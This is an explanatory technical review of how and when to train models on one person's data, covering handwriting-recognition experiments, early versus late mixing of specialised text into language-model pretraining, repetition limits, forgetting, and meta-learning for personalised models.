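- Person throughout: every second or every twelfth batch comes from the person, from the start of training to the end.
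- Person last: the network trains on general data, then for 10 or 300 steps on the person's images. This is ordinary fine-tuning.

Training on the person's data last takes the least computation, since the other two orders need a full training run for each person. Schneider and Vlachos also had doubts about putting the person's data first. A few steps on it might have no lasting effect after long training on general data, while many steps might overfit the network so badly that the general data couldn't correct it.

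The images came from a public collection of digits by about 4,000 writers, with 103 digits per writer on average. Schneider and Vlachos mirrored each digit horizontally and vertically and counted the mirror images as separate classes, which gave 30 classes and about 300 images per writer. Mirroring makes the task harder because a flipped 0 or 8 looks much like the original. Schneider and Vlachos picked 100 test writers, trained on 70% of each writer's images (about 210) and tested on the rest (about 90). The general data was about 30,000 images from 100 other writers.

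The experiment used a separate small convolutional network, a type that slides small filters across the image, for each writer in each setting. There were more than 1,000 networks, each trained for 20 epochs. All the writers had written roughly the same mix of digits, so their data differed by input shift and hardly at all by label shift. The large losses that come from missing categories therefore could not occur.

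At 128 images per step, 400 steps on 210 images amount to about 240 passes over the person's data. The table gives the number of passes for each setting, along with the lowest own accuracy among the 100 writers.

| Order | Passes over personal data | Own accuracy | General accuracy | Lowest own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | – | 98.0% | 97.9% | 86.0% |
| First, 40 steps | 24 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 82.0% |
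| First, 400 steps | 240 | 98.3% | 98.0% | 85.9% |
| Throughout, every 12th batch | 240 | 98.0% | 97.1% | 90.4% |
| Throughout, every 2nd batch | 1,430 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Last, 10 steps | 6 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 85.1% |
| Last, 300 steps | 180 | 98.3% | 97.9% | 85.9% |

Mixing in the person's images every second batch cut errors on that person's digits by a fifth, from 2.0% to 1.6%, but raised errors on general data by about half, from 2.1% to 3.2%. Training on the person's images first for 400 steps or last for 300 cut personal errors by about 15% and left general errors almost unchanged. Compared with 300 steps at the end, mixing every second batch gains 0.1 points of accuracy on the person's digits and loses 1.1 points on general data. It is therefore the better choice only if accuracy on the person's digits gets more than about 92% of the weight when the two are combined.

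Mixing helped much more for the writers whom the network read worst. The lowest accuracy on a writer's own images rose from 86% to 92%, or from about 13 misread images in 90 to about 7. One writer's score is weak evidence, but the spread between writers also shrank, from a standard deviation of 2.7 points to 1.7. On general data the spread grew. The 100 networks in that setting scored from 94.6% to 97.9%, against 97.1% to 98.3% for the baseline, so some writers' images lowered general accuracy far more than others did.

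### Other explanations for the small differences

Own accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, which is about one extra correct image for every three writers. For each order, the better of the two settings beat the baseline only at p < 0.1. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the method made no difference. With six settings and two scores each, about one of the twelve comparisons would pass that threshold by luck. The evidence is stronger for general accuracy. Mixing every second batch lowered it (p < 0.001), and training on the person first for 400 steps raised it (p < 0.01), though only by a tenth of a point.

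The baseline also complicates the comparison. Schneider and Vlachos trained it on the general data plus one writer's images, then tested it on a different writer. This keeps the number of training images equal, but the baseline's 98.0% is its accuracy on a writer it had not trained on, while every other row in the table shows accuracy on a writer the network had trained on. The gains therefore combine the benefit of having the person's data with the benefit of using it in a particular order. Separating them would require a network trained on the person's images shuffled evenly into the general data. Schneider and Vlachos left this out because they considered it equivalent to their mixing method, but shuffling evenly would give the person's images 0.7% of the training weight, compared with 8% or 50% in their mixtures.

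Yang, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users*, did include an evenly shuffled order. They predicted people's loneliness and mood from phone and wearable-device data, training on the first half of each person's record and testing on the second. The table gives own accuracy for the simpler of their two networks on three yes-or-no tasks. They didn't measure general accuracy.

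| Training data | High loneliness | High positive mood | High negative mood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other people only | 67.6% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| Other people and the person, shuffled evenly | 78.8% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Other people first, person last | 79.4% | 81.7% | 69.1% |
| Person only | 78.2% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Everyone, weighted by similarity to the person | 79.9% | 81.2% | 73.5% |

Adding the person's data alone produced 11.2 of the 11.8 points that fine-tuning gained for loneliness, but almost no gain for mood. The gain for mood appeared when the person's data came last or was used alone, and also when Yang and colleagues weighted everyone's data by similarity to the person. The order or weighting of the data can therefore account for nearly all of a gain or almost none of it, and the handwriting experiment can't show which is true for digits.

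When every second batch comes from the person, the network sees each general image about 10 times instead of 20, so the fall in general accuracy could come from the missing general images rather than from the personal ones. But when only every twelfth batch came from the person, which removes just 8% of the general batches, general accuracy still fell by 0.8 points. That is most of the 1.1-point drop, and a shortage of general images can't explain it. In another run, every second batch came from a fixed set of 1,500 randomly chosen images unrelated to the test writer, and general accuracy fell further, to 96.2%. The harm therefore seems to come from repeating a small set of images throughout training, whoever wrote them. It is unclear why about 240 passes did this damage when spread over the whole run and none when they came at the beginning.

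Finally, there was little left to gain, because the baseline already read an unfamiliar writer's digits about as accurately as the general test images (98.0% against 97.9%). Fine-tuning helps more on harder handwriting. *Fine-tuning Is a Surprisingly Effective Domain Adaptation Baseline in Handwriting Recognition* (2023) started from a recogniser trained on Czech handwriting and adapted it to 19 other writers, using 256 lines of text from each. Accuracy improved for most of them and fell for none. Fine-tuning is less reliable with very small samples. When Silva and colleagues adapted their formula recogniser to 64 writers from a public benchmark, nearly all of whom had only seven training formulas, the share of formulas it read exactly right fell by 0.37% on average.

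### Adding similar images from other writers

Schneider and Vlachos also tried to make up for the shortage of personal data by adding similar images from the general data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (here 16) and reconstructs the image from them. Images with similar numbers tend to look alike. The researchers selected either the general images closest by this measure to each of the person's images, or all the images from the writers whose digits were closest on average. Every second batch came from this selection.

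With 1,500 randomly chosen images, accuracy on the person's own handwriting was 97.5%. With 1,500 similar images it was 97.9%, which is 16% fewer errors. General accuracy was 96.2% in both cases. Using 6,500 similar images gave 97.8% on the person's own handwriting, so borrowing more images didn't help. Borrowing all of a writer's images worked about as well, with 97.8% for 5 writers and 97.7% for 21.

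All of these networks scored lower on both measures than the one that took every second batch from the person's 210 images alone, which reached 98.4% and 96.8%. This may be because they had no images from the test writer. Schneider and Vlachos describe the method as adding similar images to the person's own, but their pseudocode puts only the borrowed images into the new set. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the result shows only that images from similar strangers are a better substitute for the writer's own than images from random strangers.

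Nwadike, Li and Salam (2024), in *Improving Personalisation in Valence and Arousal Prediction using Data Augmentation*, applied the idea to fine-tuning. Their task was to track how pleasant and how intense a speaker's emotions are, using recordings of 69 people who each talked for about five minutes. They trained a shared model on 55 of them. For each of the other 14, they combined that person's one labelled minute of training data with the most similar stretches from the 55, then fine-tuned the model. Their best result was 0.78 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect. The competition's baseline scored 0.72 when they reran it, though its organisers had reported 0.76. The gains came mainly from types of input, such as certain audio or video features, that had performed poorly to begin with. They, too, measured accuracy only for the people they had adapted the model to.

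Similarity is hard to estimate from little data. Yang and colleagues weighted people by similarity, added a term that pushes the personal model away from dissimilar people, and updated the weights during training. This gave the best result on most of their tasks. But when they predicted blood sugar after meals from about ten days of data per person, the simpler network's typical error was 5,825 with this method, compared with 2,538 with even shuffling, and the weights fluctuated throughout training.

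### Whether early training leaves a lasting mark

Training on the person's data first can help only if some of its effect lasts through thousands of later steps on other people's data. Two older lines of research show that early training can have lasting effects, although in both cases the effects were harmful.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained an image classifier on blurred photos and then on sharp ones for 160 more epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched one trained only on sharp photos, and its final error was up to three times as high. They call this early phase a critical period, after the period in which an untreated cataract can permanently damage a child's eyesight. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30, and little or none when they began late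 in training.

The damage also depended on the kind of disturbance. Training on upside-down photos or scrambled labels did no lasting harm once Achille and colleagues corrected the photos or labels. Replacing the photos with random noise did less harm than blurring them, because blurred photos still carry information and train the early layers for images without fine detail. The Fisher information of the weights rose steeply in the first epochs and then fell. The important connections moved to different layers only in networks that switched to sharp photos early enough.

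Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that training on part of the data first can harm a network even when nothing is wrong with that data. They trained a network on a random half of a photo collection, then continued on all of it. This warm-started network fitted the training photos as well as a network trained on everything from the beginning, but it was less accurate on new photos. It scored 74.4% against 78.0% on ten kinds of object, and 35.0% against 41.4% on a hundred kinds. On photos of house numbers the gap was only 0.1 points. A few epochs on the half were enough to cause damage. Logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point, was barely affected.

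One possible mechanism is that the warm-started network already fits the old examples, so the new ones produce much larger gradients and dominate the updates. Ash and Adams reduced the problem with a method they call "shrink and perturb", which multiplies all the weights by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before the second stage.

Later work has made both effects look less permanent:

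- Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, replicated both. Starting with only 1,000 photos lowered final accuracy even after 160 epochs on the full collection, and this did more damage than starting with heavily corrupted photos. But the step size had been shrinking throughout. Resetting it to its initial value before the second stage closed the warm-start gap completely and most of the gap from blur.
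- *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also closed the warm-start gap by raising the step size again, but got the full benefit only when the weights could not grow during the first stage.
- *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that with shrink and perturb, continued training can be faster than training from scratch and sometimes more accurate.

But the effects occur in more than one kind of network. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and the harm grew with the number of layers.

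One writer's digits contain the same kinds of strokes and edges as anyone else's, so they are unlikely to harm the early layers as blur does. The greater risk in training on the person first is the tiny number of images, as in Pawlak's experiment. Even so, in the handwriting study, 240 passes over 210 images did not measurably reduce general accuracy. This may be because digits are easy to classify, which would also fit the very small gap that Ash and Adams found on house numbers.

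The remedies for a bad start may not help a developer who wants the person's influence to last. Ash and Adams found step sizes and batch sizes that closed the gap, but the resulting weights had little correlation with those from the first stage, and the network took about as long to train as a fresh one, so its early training was in effect erased. Resetting the step size or shrinking the weights could also erase what the network had learned about the person. This makes the result for 400 early steps harder to explain, since both scores were slightly above the baseline. The gain in own accuracy is weak evidence (p < 0.1) that the network kept something useful from the person's data.

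### Noise from the order of the data

Shuffling the same data differently can also change a network's accuracy, sometimes by more than the differences that Schneider and Vlachos were trying to measure. Iyer (2026), in *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale*, fine-tuned a language model with about 900 million weights on security advisories and a dictionary of hacking techniques, with some general conversations mixed in as replay. Two versions trained on the same rows for the same number of epochs and differed only in how a fixed shuffle had ordered them. On questions about the advisories, one version gave 35.1% of the expected facts and the other 22.1%. On 40 general questions, they gave 37.7% and 31.0%.

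Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 37.9% on the general questions. Fine-tuning appeared to leave that score no lower with one ordering and almost 7 points lower with the other. Each figure is the average of two runs on a small test, and Iyer treats differences of about 10 points between such averages as noise. The loss on held-back text was almost identical in every run, so it did not reveal these differences.

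Order matters partly because of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, analysed AdamW, a close relative of the Adam optimiser that Schneider and Vlachos used. AdamW doesn't follow each batch's gradient directly. It follows a running average that typically keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the new gradient. A batch therefore goes on influencing the weights for many steps after the network has processed it. With k steps left, counting its own, it has had about

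1 − 0.9ᵏ

of its full effect by the end. In a stretch of 16 steps, that is 0.815 for the opening batch and 0.1 for the closing one. Swapping the two changes where the weights end up, even if the gradients themselves stay the same. Without the running average, every batch would count equally, and order would matter only through the much smaller changes in the gradients along the way.

Sweeney fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. Comparing one run of each mixture identified the wrong mixture as better 44% of the time at the largest step size, and 16.5% of the time at a quarter of that step size.

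Shuffling can add less noise than a small test set. Silva and colleagues repeated every fine-tuning run with five shuffles of the same 20 formulas, and scores typically varied by 1 to 3 points, or about one of the 46 test formulas. The small test set added far more uncertainty, since a shared model that read 50% of a writer's formulas correctly had a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 64%. With larger tests, randomness in training can add more noise than the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports about twice as much variance from repeating a fine-tuning run with a different shuffle and different starting values for the adapter as from the choice of test questions. For models trained from scratch, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss varied almost as much when only the data order changed as when only the initial weights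 changed, with standard deviations of 0.0072 and 0.0076.

Sweeney gives a formula for the number of runs that a fair comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the usual 5% level, when single runs vary with standard deviation σ, each side needs about

15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

runs. If the noise is as large as the gap, that means 16 runs per side, and if it is twice as large, 63.

This is the standard calculation for comparing two averages, so it also works for the spread between writers in the handwriting study. Accuracy on a writer's own digits had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so detecting the 0.3-point gain from 400 early steps would take about 1,270 writers per side, and Schneider and Vlachos had 100. Comparing the same writers under both orders would reduce the number needed, because much of the spread comes from some people's digits being harder to read. Mixing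 every second batch lowered general accuracy by 1.1 points, and the standard deviation there was 0.9 points, so about 11 networks per side would have been enough to detect the fall.

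## Specialised data early or late in training a language model

The most detailed recent experiments on when to introduce scarce data into training used data on subjects such as music, chemistry and computer code. None of them adapted a model to an individual, so any conclusions about one person's data are inferences. The experiments measured loss on unseen text from the subject, which stands in for accuracy for that person, and loss on unseen web text, which stands in for accuracy for everyone else.

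Developers usually train a language model on billions of tokens of general text, a stage called pretraining, before they fine-tune it on specialised text. The experiments below moved some of the specialised text into pretraining, much as the handwriting networks were trained on the person's data throughout.

### Mixing a subject into pretraining

The main experiment is in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of training data matters. The researchers pretrained language models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly from a general web collection. In some runs, 0.1, 1, 2 or 5% of the tokens came instead from a specialised collection of about 300 million tokens of music (largely tunes in a letter-based notation), chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned every model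 on that same collection until its loss on unseen specialised text stopped falling. They searched for good step sizes in each case, so the models pretrained only on general text had a fair chance.

Early exposure, meaning specialised text during pretraining, lowered the loss after fine-tuning on all three subjects.

| Subject | Reduction in loss | Pretraining needed for the same loss | Share of the gap to a model three times larger that it closed |
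| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times less | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times less | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times less | 23% |

A reduction of 1 or 2% can represent a lot of training. On music, the model with early exposure needed only about 114 billion tokens to reach the loss that took the other model 200 billion. The largest gains from a 2% mixture were 6 points on mathematics problems and 4 points on music theory. On proofs, the figure of 133% means that early exposure closed the whole gap between a small and a large ordinary model, then went beyond it by a third of that gap. The company's summary describes this as beating the larger model "by 33%", which is a much bigger claim.

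Mixing in up to 5% specialised data left the loss on general text almost unchanged at the end of pretraining, although a 10% mixture raised it noticeably. Fine-tuning then raised the general loss less in the models that had already seen the subject. In the chemistry experiments, models with larger mixtures ended with lower loss on both chemistry and general text.

The researchers attribute the smaller rise to a better starting point. A model that has never seen music notation begins fine-tuning with a high loss on it and has to change a lot. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, derive a bound that points the same way. The rise in general loss during fine-tuning is at most

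C + η × L × (starting loss − best possible loss),

where both losses in the brackets are on the specialised data, η is the step size and L measures how sharply the general loss can curve. C adds up how strongly the general and specialised gradients oppose each other at each step. Early exposure lowers the starting loss and so shrinks the second part. This is an upper limit on forgetting and not a prediction of it, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that its smoothness assumptions hold throughout the training of a large model.

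DatologyAI also compared early exposure with replay on music, with general text making up 0, 10 or 20% of the fine-tuning data. Replay slowed overfitting, and a 10% share lowered the music loss of the model without early exposure. That model still had a higher music loss than one with early exposure and no replay, and early exposure gave a lower music loss at every replay share. The comparison measured only music loss, so it doesn't show which method better protects the general score.

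### Why the surrounding text may curb overfitting

DatologyAI's researchers explain the gain on the specialised subject as protection against overfitting. During fine-tuning, every batch consists of specialised text, and the loss on unseen music started to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the same text makes up only a few percent of each batch, and the general text around it makes it harder to memorise. A model whose pretraining data was 5% music had already made 33 passes over that music before fine-tuning, yet it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had not trained on the music before.

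A separate experiment supports this explanation for academic papers but not for computer code. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, split the training of small language models between web text that never repeated and specialised text that repeated up to 32 times. Repeating academic papers did much less harm when they made up a small share of the training, but repeating code raised the loss on unseen code in the same way however much of the training was code. Jha and colleagues suggest that general text helps only when it resembles the repeated text, and web pages are more like papers than code.

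That is hard to reconcile with DatologyAI's results, in which music notation, the subject least like web text, gained the most. Both can be true if a subject less like web text gains more from an early start but is protected less by each repetition, though neither group tested that.

Jha and colleagues found that more repetition raised the loss on web text, the measure of general performance, only when the repeated text made up about half or more of the training. Even heavy repetition did little harm when the repeated text was a small share of the data.

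### How many times the model sees the same text

The number of passes over the specialised text, E, follows from three quantities:

E = T × δ / D,

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ is the share of them that comes from the specialised collection and D is the size of that collection. With T at 200 billion, δ at 2% and D at 300 million, the model makes about 13 passes.

For one person, D is far smaller. English text has roughly three words for every four tokens, so 3 million tokens is about 2.2 million words. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day would need six years to write that much. The next table applies the formula to a run of 200 billion tokens.

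| Size of collection | Time to write it at 1,000 words a day | Passes at 0.1% | Passes at 1% | Passes at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 million tokens | 6 years | 67 | 670 | 3,300 |
| 30 million tokens | 62 years | 7 | 67 | 330 |
| 300 million tokens | 620 years | 0.7 | 7 | 33 |

DatologyAI's researchers repeated the music experiment with subsets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. With the full 300 million, the gain from early exposure held at every length of pretraining. With the smaller sets, the gain shrank as pretraining got longer, and in some cases the model did worse than one trained on the music only in fine-tuning.

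They then tried adding the music late, by taking a model pretrained on 180 billion tokens of general text and training it on 20 billion more with a 1% mixture. This worked better than mixing from the start on the 30-million-token set, but the model still overfitted on the 3-million-token set.

Much of the harm from early exposure to small datasets probably came from the number of passes over the data, and a small dataset makes a high number hard to avoid. At 200 billion tokens of pretraining, the smallest mixture the researchers tried already took the model over the 3-million-token set 67 times. On the 30-million-token set, the mixtures jumped from 7 passes to 67. So no run gave either small set the 13 to 33 passes that had worked with the full collection. With only 40 billion tokens of pretraining, the same list of mixtures did include about 13 passes for both small sets, and early exposure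 lowered the loss by at least 0.5% at all three sizes. This matters for individuals because almost nobody writes 30 million tokens, so judging by dataset size alone would rule out early exposure for practically everyone.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied repetition in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. They mixed scarce text, such as 50 million tokens of German, into abundant English text. Overfitting on the German began after about the same number of passes regardless of its share of the mixture, its size or the length of training. The best number of passes grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, or about 30 for the smallest sets in a three-way mixture. When developers repeat an entire dataset with no fresh text, the usual rule is to stop at about four passes.

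Their formula for the value of repeated text shows why further passes stop helping. After r passes, a collection of D tokens is worth

D × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k)))

tokens of fresh text, where k is a number fitted to the experiments. If k were 5, then 15 passes would make the collection worth 5.7 times its size, and no number of passes could make it worth more than 6 times. For someone with 3 million tokens, that is a ceiling of 18 million. The model can memorise the text more thoroughly after that, but it learns almost nothing new about how the person writes.

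The best number of passes was lower in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), at about 5 for mathematics and fewer for code, encyclopedia articles and medical text. The amount of unique text hardly affected the best count (a correlation of 0.018), which supports reading DatologyAI's results in terms of passes. The best count was higher for more predictable subjects, on which the model reached a lower loss (a correlation of −0.944 between loss and best count). Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each pass teaches the network more of the underlying pattern but also more of the noise, so the best count is lower for noisier text.

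The type of network matters as well. Jha and colleagues compared ordinary language models with mixture-of-experts models, a design now used in many large models, which hold many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token. In the smallest models, 8 passes did little harm to the ordinary networks. In the mixture-of-experts networks, harm appeared at 4 passes, and by 32 they had lost their advantage over the ordinary ones.

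These estimates run from about 4 passes to about 30, but if one person's 3 million tokens made up 1% of the training data, the model would see them about 670 times. For 15 passes, the person's text would have to make up about 0.02% of the 200 billion tokens, or one token in 4,400. Li and colleagues cite evidence that a model may fail to learn a knowledge-heavy subject at all when that subject's share of the data falls below some threshold. One person's text might therefore be too sparse to learn from at any share low enough to avoid overfitting. DatologyAI did not test this, since the lowest share it tried was more than four times that 0.02%.

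### Skills that last through later training

Developers often train a specialised model again, which puts its new skill at risk of catastrophic forgetting. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models on web text, fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of specialised data, then fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens of unrelated data. In the main example, the specialised data was music and the unrelated data was chemistry, and they measured the loss on music before and after the chemistry training. Most of their models had 135 million weights, and they repeated the main comparisons with models that had a billion.

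Feng and colleagues also included a share λ of the music collection once in pretraining, varying λ from 0 to 1. λ is the number of passes in the formula above. They then ran the second stage until the music loss stopped improving.

Right after that stage, the models with and without early exposure had nearly the same music loss. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more of the music in pretraining had lower music loss. This held for collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. Testing the models only right after specialisation would therefore have missed the benefit of early exposure.

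In that experiment, the models with early exposure saw more music in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every model saw the music exactly once, with a share λ in pretraining and the rest in the second stage. Putting more of the music in pretraining now made the model worse at music right after the second stage, because less music was left for that stage, which trains on music alone. It still made the model better at music after the chemistry training. They conclude that the best split is between all-early and all-late. The exact split presumably depends on how much more training the model will get, since a model with no further training should do best with all the music in the second stage.

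The benefit also appeared across many combinations of step size, batch size and subject. The one exception among the billion-weight models was a collection of instructions, where early exposure didn't noticeably help the model keep the specialised skill, though it did help preserve general ability. With a different, more modern collection of instructions, early exposure helped the model keep the skill too.

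Feng and colleagues also combined early exposure with replay and with dropout, both applied in the second stage. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. In the small models, each method helped the skill last even longer. In the billion-weight models, replay did little for the skill and mainly protected the general score, while dropout helped the skill but often raised the general loss.

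They looked for the same pattern in OLMo-2, a public model with 7 billion weights, whose pretraining they couldn't change. They used the pretrained model's loss on each example to estimate how familiar it already was, then trained the instruction-tuned version further on chemistry. The model forgot familiar examples about four times less than unfamiliar ones it had handled equally well before the chemistry training. This is a correlation, but it comes from a much larger model than the main experiments.

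### A linear model of why early data lasts

To explain the results, Feng and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network. Such a network learns the strongest features first and stores each feature as a product of two weights. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can change, and a feature that is missing after pretraining stays missing.

Suppose a network receives three independent inputs a, b and c, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The right answer is 10a + b in general text and chemistry, and 10a + 2b + 4c in music. The input c never occurs in general text. Suppose also that pretraining ends when the network has learned two features.

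Trained only on general text, the network learns a and b. Training on music then moves the weight on b from 1 to 2 but can't create c, which leaves a mean squared error of 4² = 16 on music. Training on chemistry after that moves the weight on b back to 1, which raises the error on music to 17.

Suppose instead that half of the pretraining text is music. During pretraining, the strength of c is 4/2 = 2 and the strength of b is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The network learns a and c. Training on music then raises c to 4 and leaves an error of 2² = 4, because the network hasn't learned b. Training on chemistry doesn't change c, because chemistry text never contains it, so the error on music stays at 4.

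Early exposure thus lets the network store the skill in a feature that later training doesn't change. Without it, the network has to change a feature that general text also uses, and the next round of training reverses the change. In this example, c overtakes b once music makes up more than a third of the text. If c is stronger, a smaller share is enough.

The published proof has a flaw that the example avoids. It assumes that c is less than half as strong as the gap between b's values in music and in general text, and also that mixing can make c stronger than b, but these assumptions contradict each other. If music makes up a share α of the text, mixing gives c a strength of α times its value in music. It gives b a strength of at least α times b's value in music, which is more than twice c's. The argument seems to work without the first assumption.

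The linear model also wrongly predicts the effect on general text. In the model, the network with early exposure never learns b, so it ends with an error of 1 on general text, while the other network ends with none. In the real experiments, early exposure lowered the general loss. The linear model is best treated as an explanation of why the skill lasts.

### When to start and how much to mix in

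When specialised data is scarce and has to be repeated, the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of repetition. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using code, of which they had 196 billion tokens, enough that none had to be repeated. They studied midtraining, a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning in which specialised data makes up part of the training mixture. In this experiment, their models had 70 or 160 million weights and trained on 128 billion tokens in total. They introduced the code after 12 to 105 billion tokens, and it made up 10 to 80% of the text from then on.

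The best share of code depended on when it was introduced. An 80% share gave the lowest loss on code when introduced early, but did much worse than a 10% share when introduced at 105 billion tokens.

A larger share of code didn't make up for a late start. Loss on code was lowest when code made up 10% of the training data from 42 billion tokens onward, higher with 20% from 63 billion, and highest with 30% from 84 billion. If all three runs continued to 128 billion tokens, they included about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code, so the runs that started later did worse despite training on more code.

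Liu and colleagues suggest that the network becomes less able to change as training goes on. Another possible cause is their step size, which shrank on a fixed schedule to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. Pawlak found that resetting the step size removed much of a similar effect in image networks. Small steps would explain why the network learned little from late code, but not why more late code did harm. The step size may also explain why adding music late worked for DatologyAI. Its schedule was set for 2 trillion tokens, but training stopped at 200 billion, so the steps were still close to full size at the end.

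Liu and colleagues also compared midtraining with an abrupt switch to specialised text alone. The table gives losses for the model with 160 million weights after fine-tuning on Python code or on school mathematics problems.

| Fine-tuning data | Pretraining | Loss on the subject | Loss on web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python code | Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| Python code | 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens | 2.134 | 5.079 |
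| Python code | Code alone from 83 billion tokens | 2.219 | 5.369 |
| Mathematics | Web text only | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Mathematics | 12% mathematics, mixed in earlier | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics alone from 105 billion tokens | 1.159 | 5.326 |

The mixtures had the lowest loss on both the specialised subject and web text. The abrupt switch to specialised text lowered the loss on the subject, though only slightly for mathematics, and raised the loss on web text above that of the model trained only on web text. Because the switch also came later than the mixture, the comparison can't separate the benefit of keeping general text from the benefit of starting early. For the smallest model, however, the mathematics mixture gave a loss on web text no lower than training on web text alone did.

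In the code runs, the advantage on code appeared soon after code entered the training data, but the advantage on web text emerged only after about 42 billion tokens. A developer who adds specialised data very late may therefore get some of the gain on the subject but little of the protection for general text.

### Applying this to one person's data

The benefit of early exposure to one person's text probably depends mainly on how unusual that text is. DatologyAI tested this with translation from English into Japanese, varying the amount of ordinary Japanese text in the pretraining data. Adding translated sentences early lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the general text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. Liu and colleagues likewise found the largest gains when the specialised mixture was much closer to the fine-tuning data than web text was, and almost none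 from adding instructions or better web pages. Most people's emails and essays resemble web text far more than music notation does, so I expect gains nearer to the 0.8% for chemistry, or smaller.

The remaining evidence bears on how a developer could use a small personal dataset:

- The loss that a general-only model reaches after ordinary fine-tuning was the only measure that ranked DatologyAI's three subjects correctly by how much early exposure helped. Three subjects are a small sample, but the test is cheap. If fine-tuning a shared model on someone's text still leaves a high loss, early exposure has more to offer.
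- Private messages are short and hard to predict. If the pattern that Li and colleagues found extends to them, they will tolerate fewer passes than mathematics does.
- Adding similar text from other people may work better than repeating one person's. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the best 1% of a web collection (26 million tokens) with using a broader, slightly worse selection from the top tenth. After 30 billion tokens, the broader selection gave a loss of 2.33 and the narrow one 2.80.
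- The results from Feng and colleagues matter most for a personal copy that its developer will train again, for example to add a new feature. Such an update could erase the adaptation to the person, and early exposure might help it survive.

Most of this is too expensive to do for one person. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens for five passes processes 15 million tokens, while pretraining a separate base model on 200 billion processes about 13,000 times as many. DatologyAI's researchers estimate that their small specialised model becomes cheaper overall than fine-tuning a model three times its size after about a trillion tokens of use. A company with many customers can reach that total, but one person using a million tokens a day would take about 2,700 years.

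Late mixing takes less compute because every personal copy can branch off from the same shared model. A final phase of 20 billion tokens still takes 1,300 times as much compute as fine-tuning, but the phase could be much shorter. Rearranging the formula gives T = E × D / δ, so 15 passes over 3 million tokens at a 5% share take 900 million tokens, or 60 times the compute of fine-tuning. Late mixing at that length amounts to fine-tuning with 95% replay, far above the 20% that DatologyAI tried.

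## Training the shared model so that it adapts well

All users can start from the same shared model, but fine-tuning it separately for each person takes computation in proportion to the number of users. If every user will fine-tune the shared model, the developer should judge it by how well the fine-tuned copies perform. The model with the best average accuracy before fine-tuning is not necessarily the best starting point.

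Ordinary shared training looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss over N people:

(1/N) × Σ Lᵢ(w),

where Lᵢ is the loss on person i's data. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, proposed minimising the loss that remains after each person has taken one step of fine-tuning:

(1/N) × Σ Lᵢ(w − a × ∇Lᵢ(w)).

Here ∇Lᵢ(w) is the gradient on person i's data and a is the step size of fine-tuning. The formula comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017 to train networks that learn new tasks from a few examples. In this version each person is a task.

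### Two people and one weight

Suppose the model has one weight, w, and Ana's loss is 4w² while Ben's is (w − 1)². Ana's best weight is 0 and Ben's is 1. With a step size of a = 0.1, one gradient step on Ana's loss moves the weight four-fifths of the way to her best weight, but one step on Ben's loss moves it only a fifth of the way to his, because her loss is steeper. If both steps start from w, the losses afterward are 0.16w² for Ana and 0.64(1 − w)² for Ben.

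The average loss before fine-tuning is lowest at w = 0.2, and the average loss after one step is lowest at w = 0.8.

| Shared weight | Average loss before | Ana after one step | Ben after one step | Average loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The model adapts quickly to Ana's data, so the better starting point is close to Ben's best weight. If both losses were equally steep, both objectives would give the same weight. If fine-tuning continued until both losses stopped falling, the starting point wouldn't matter in this example.

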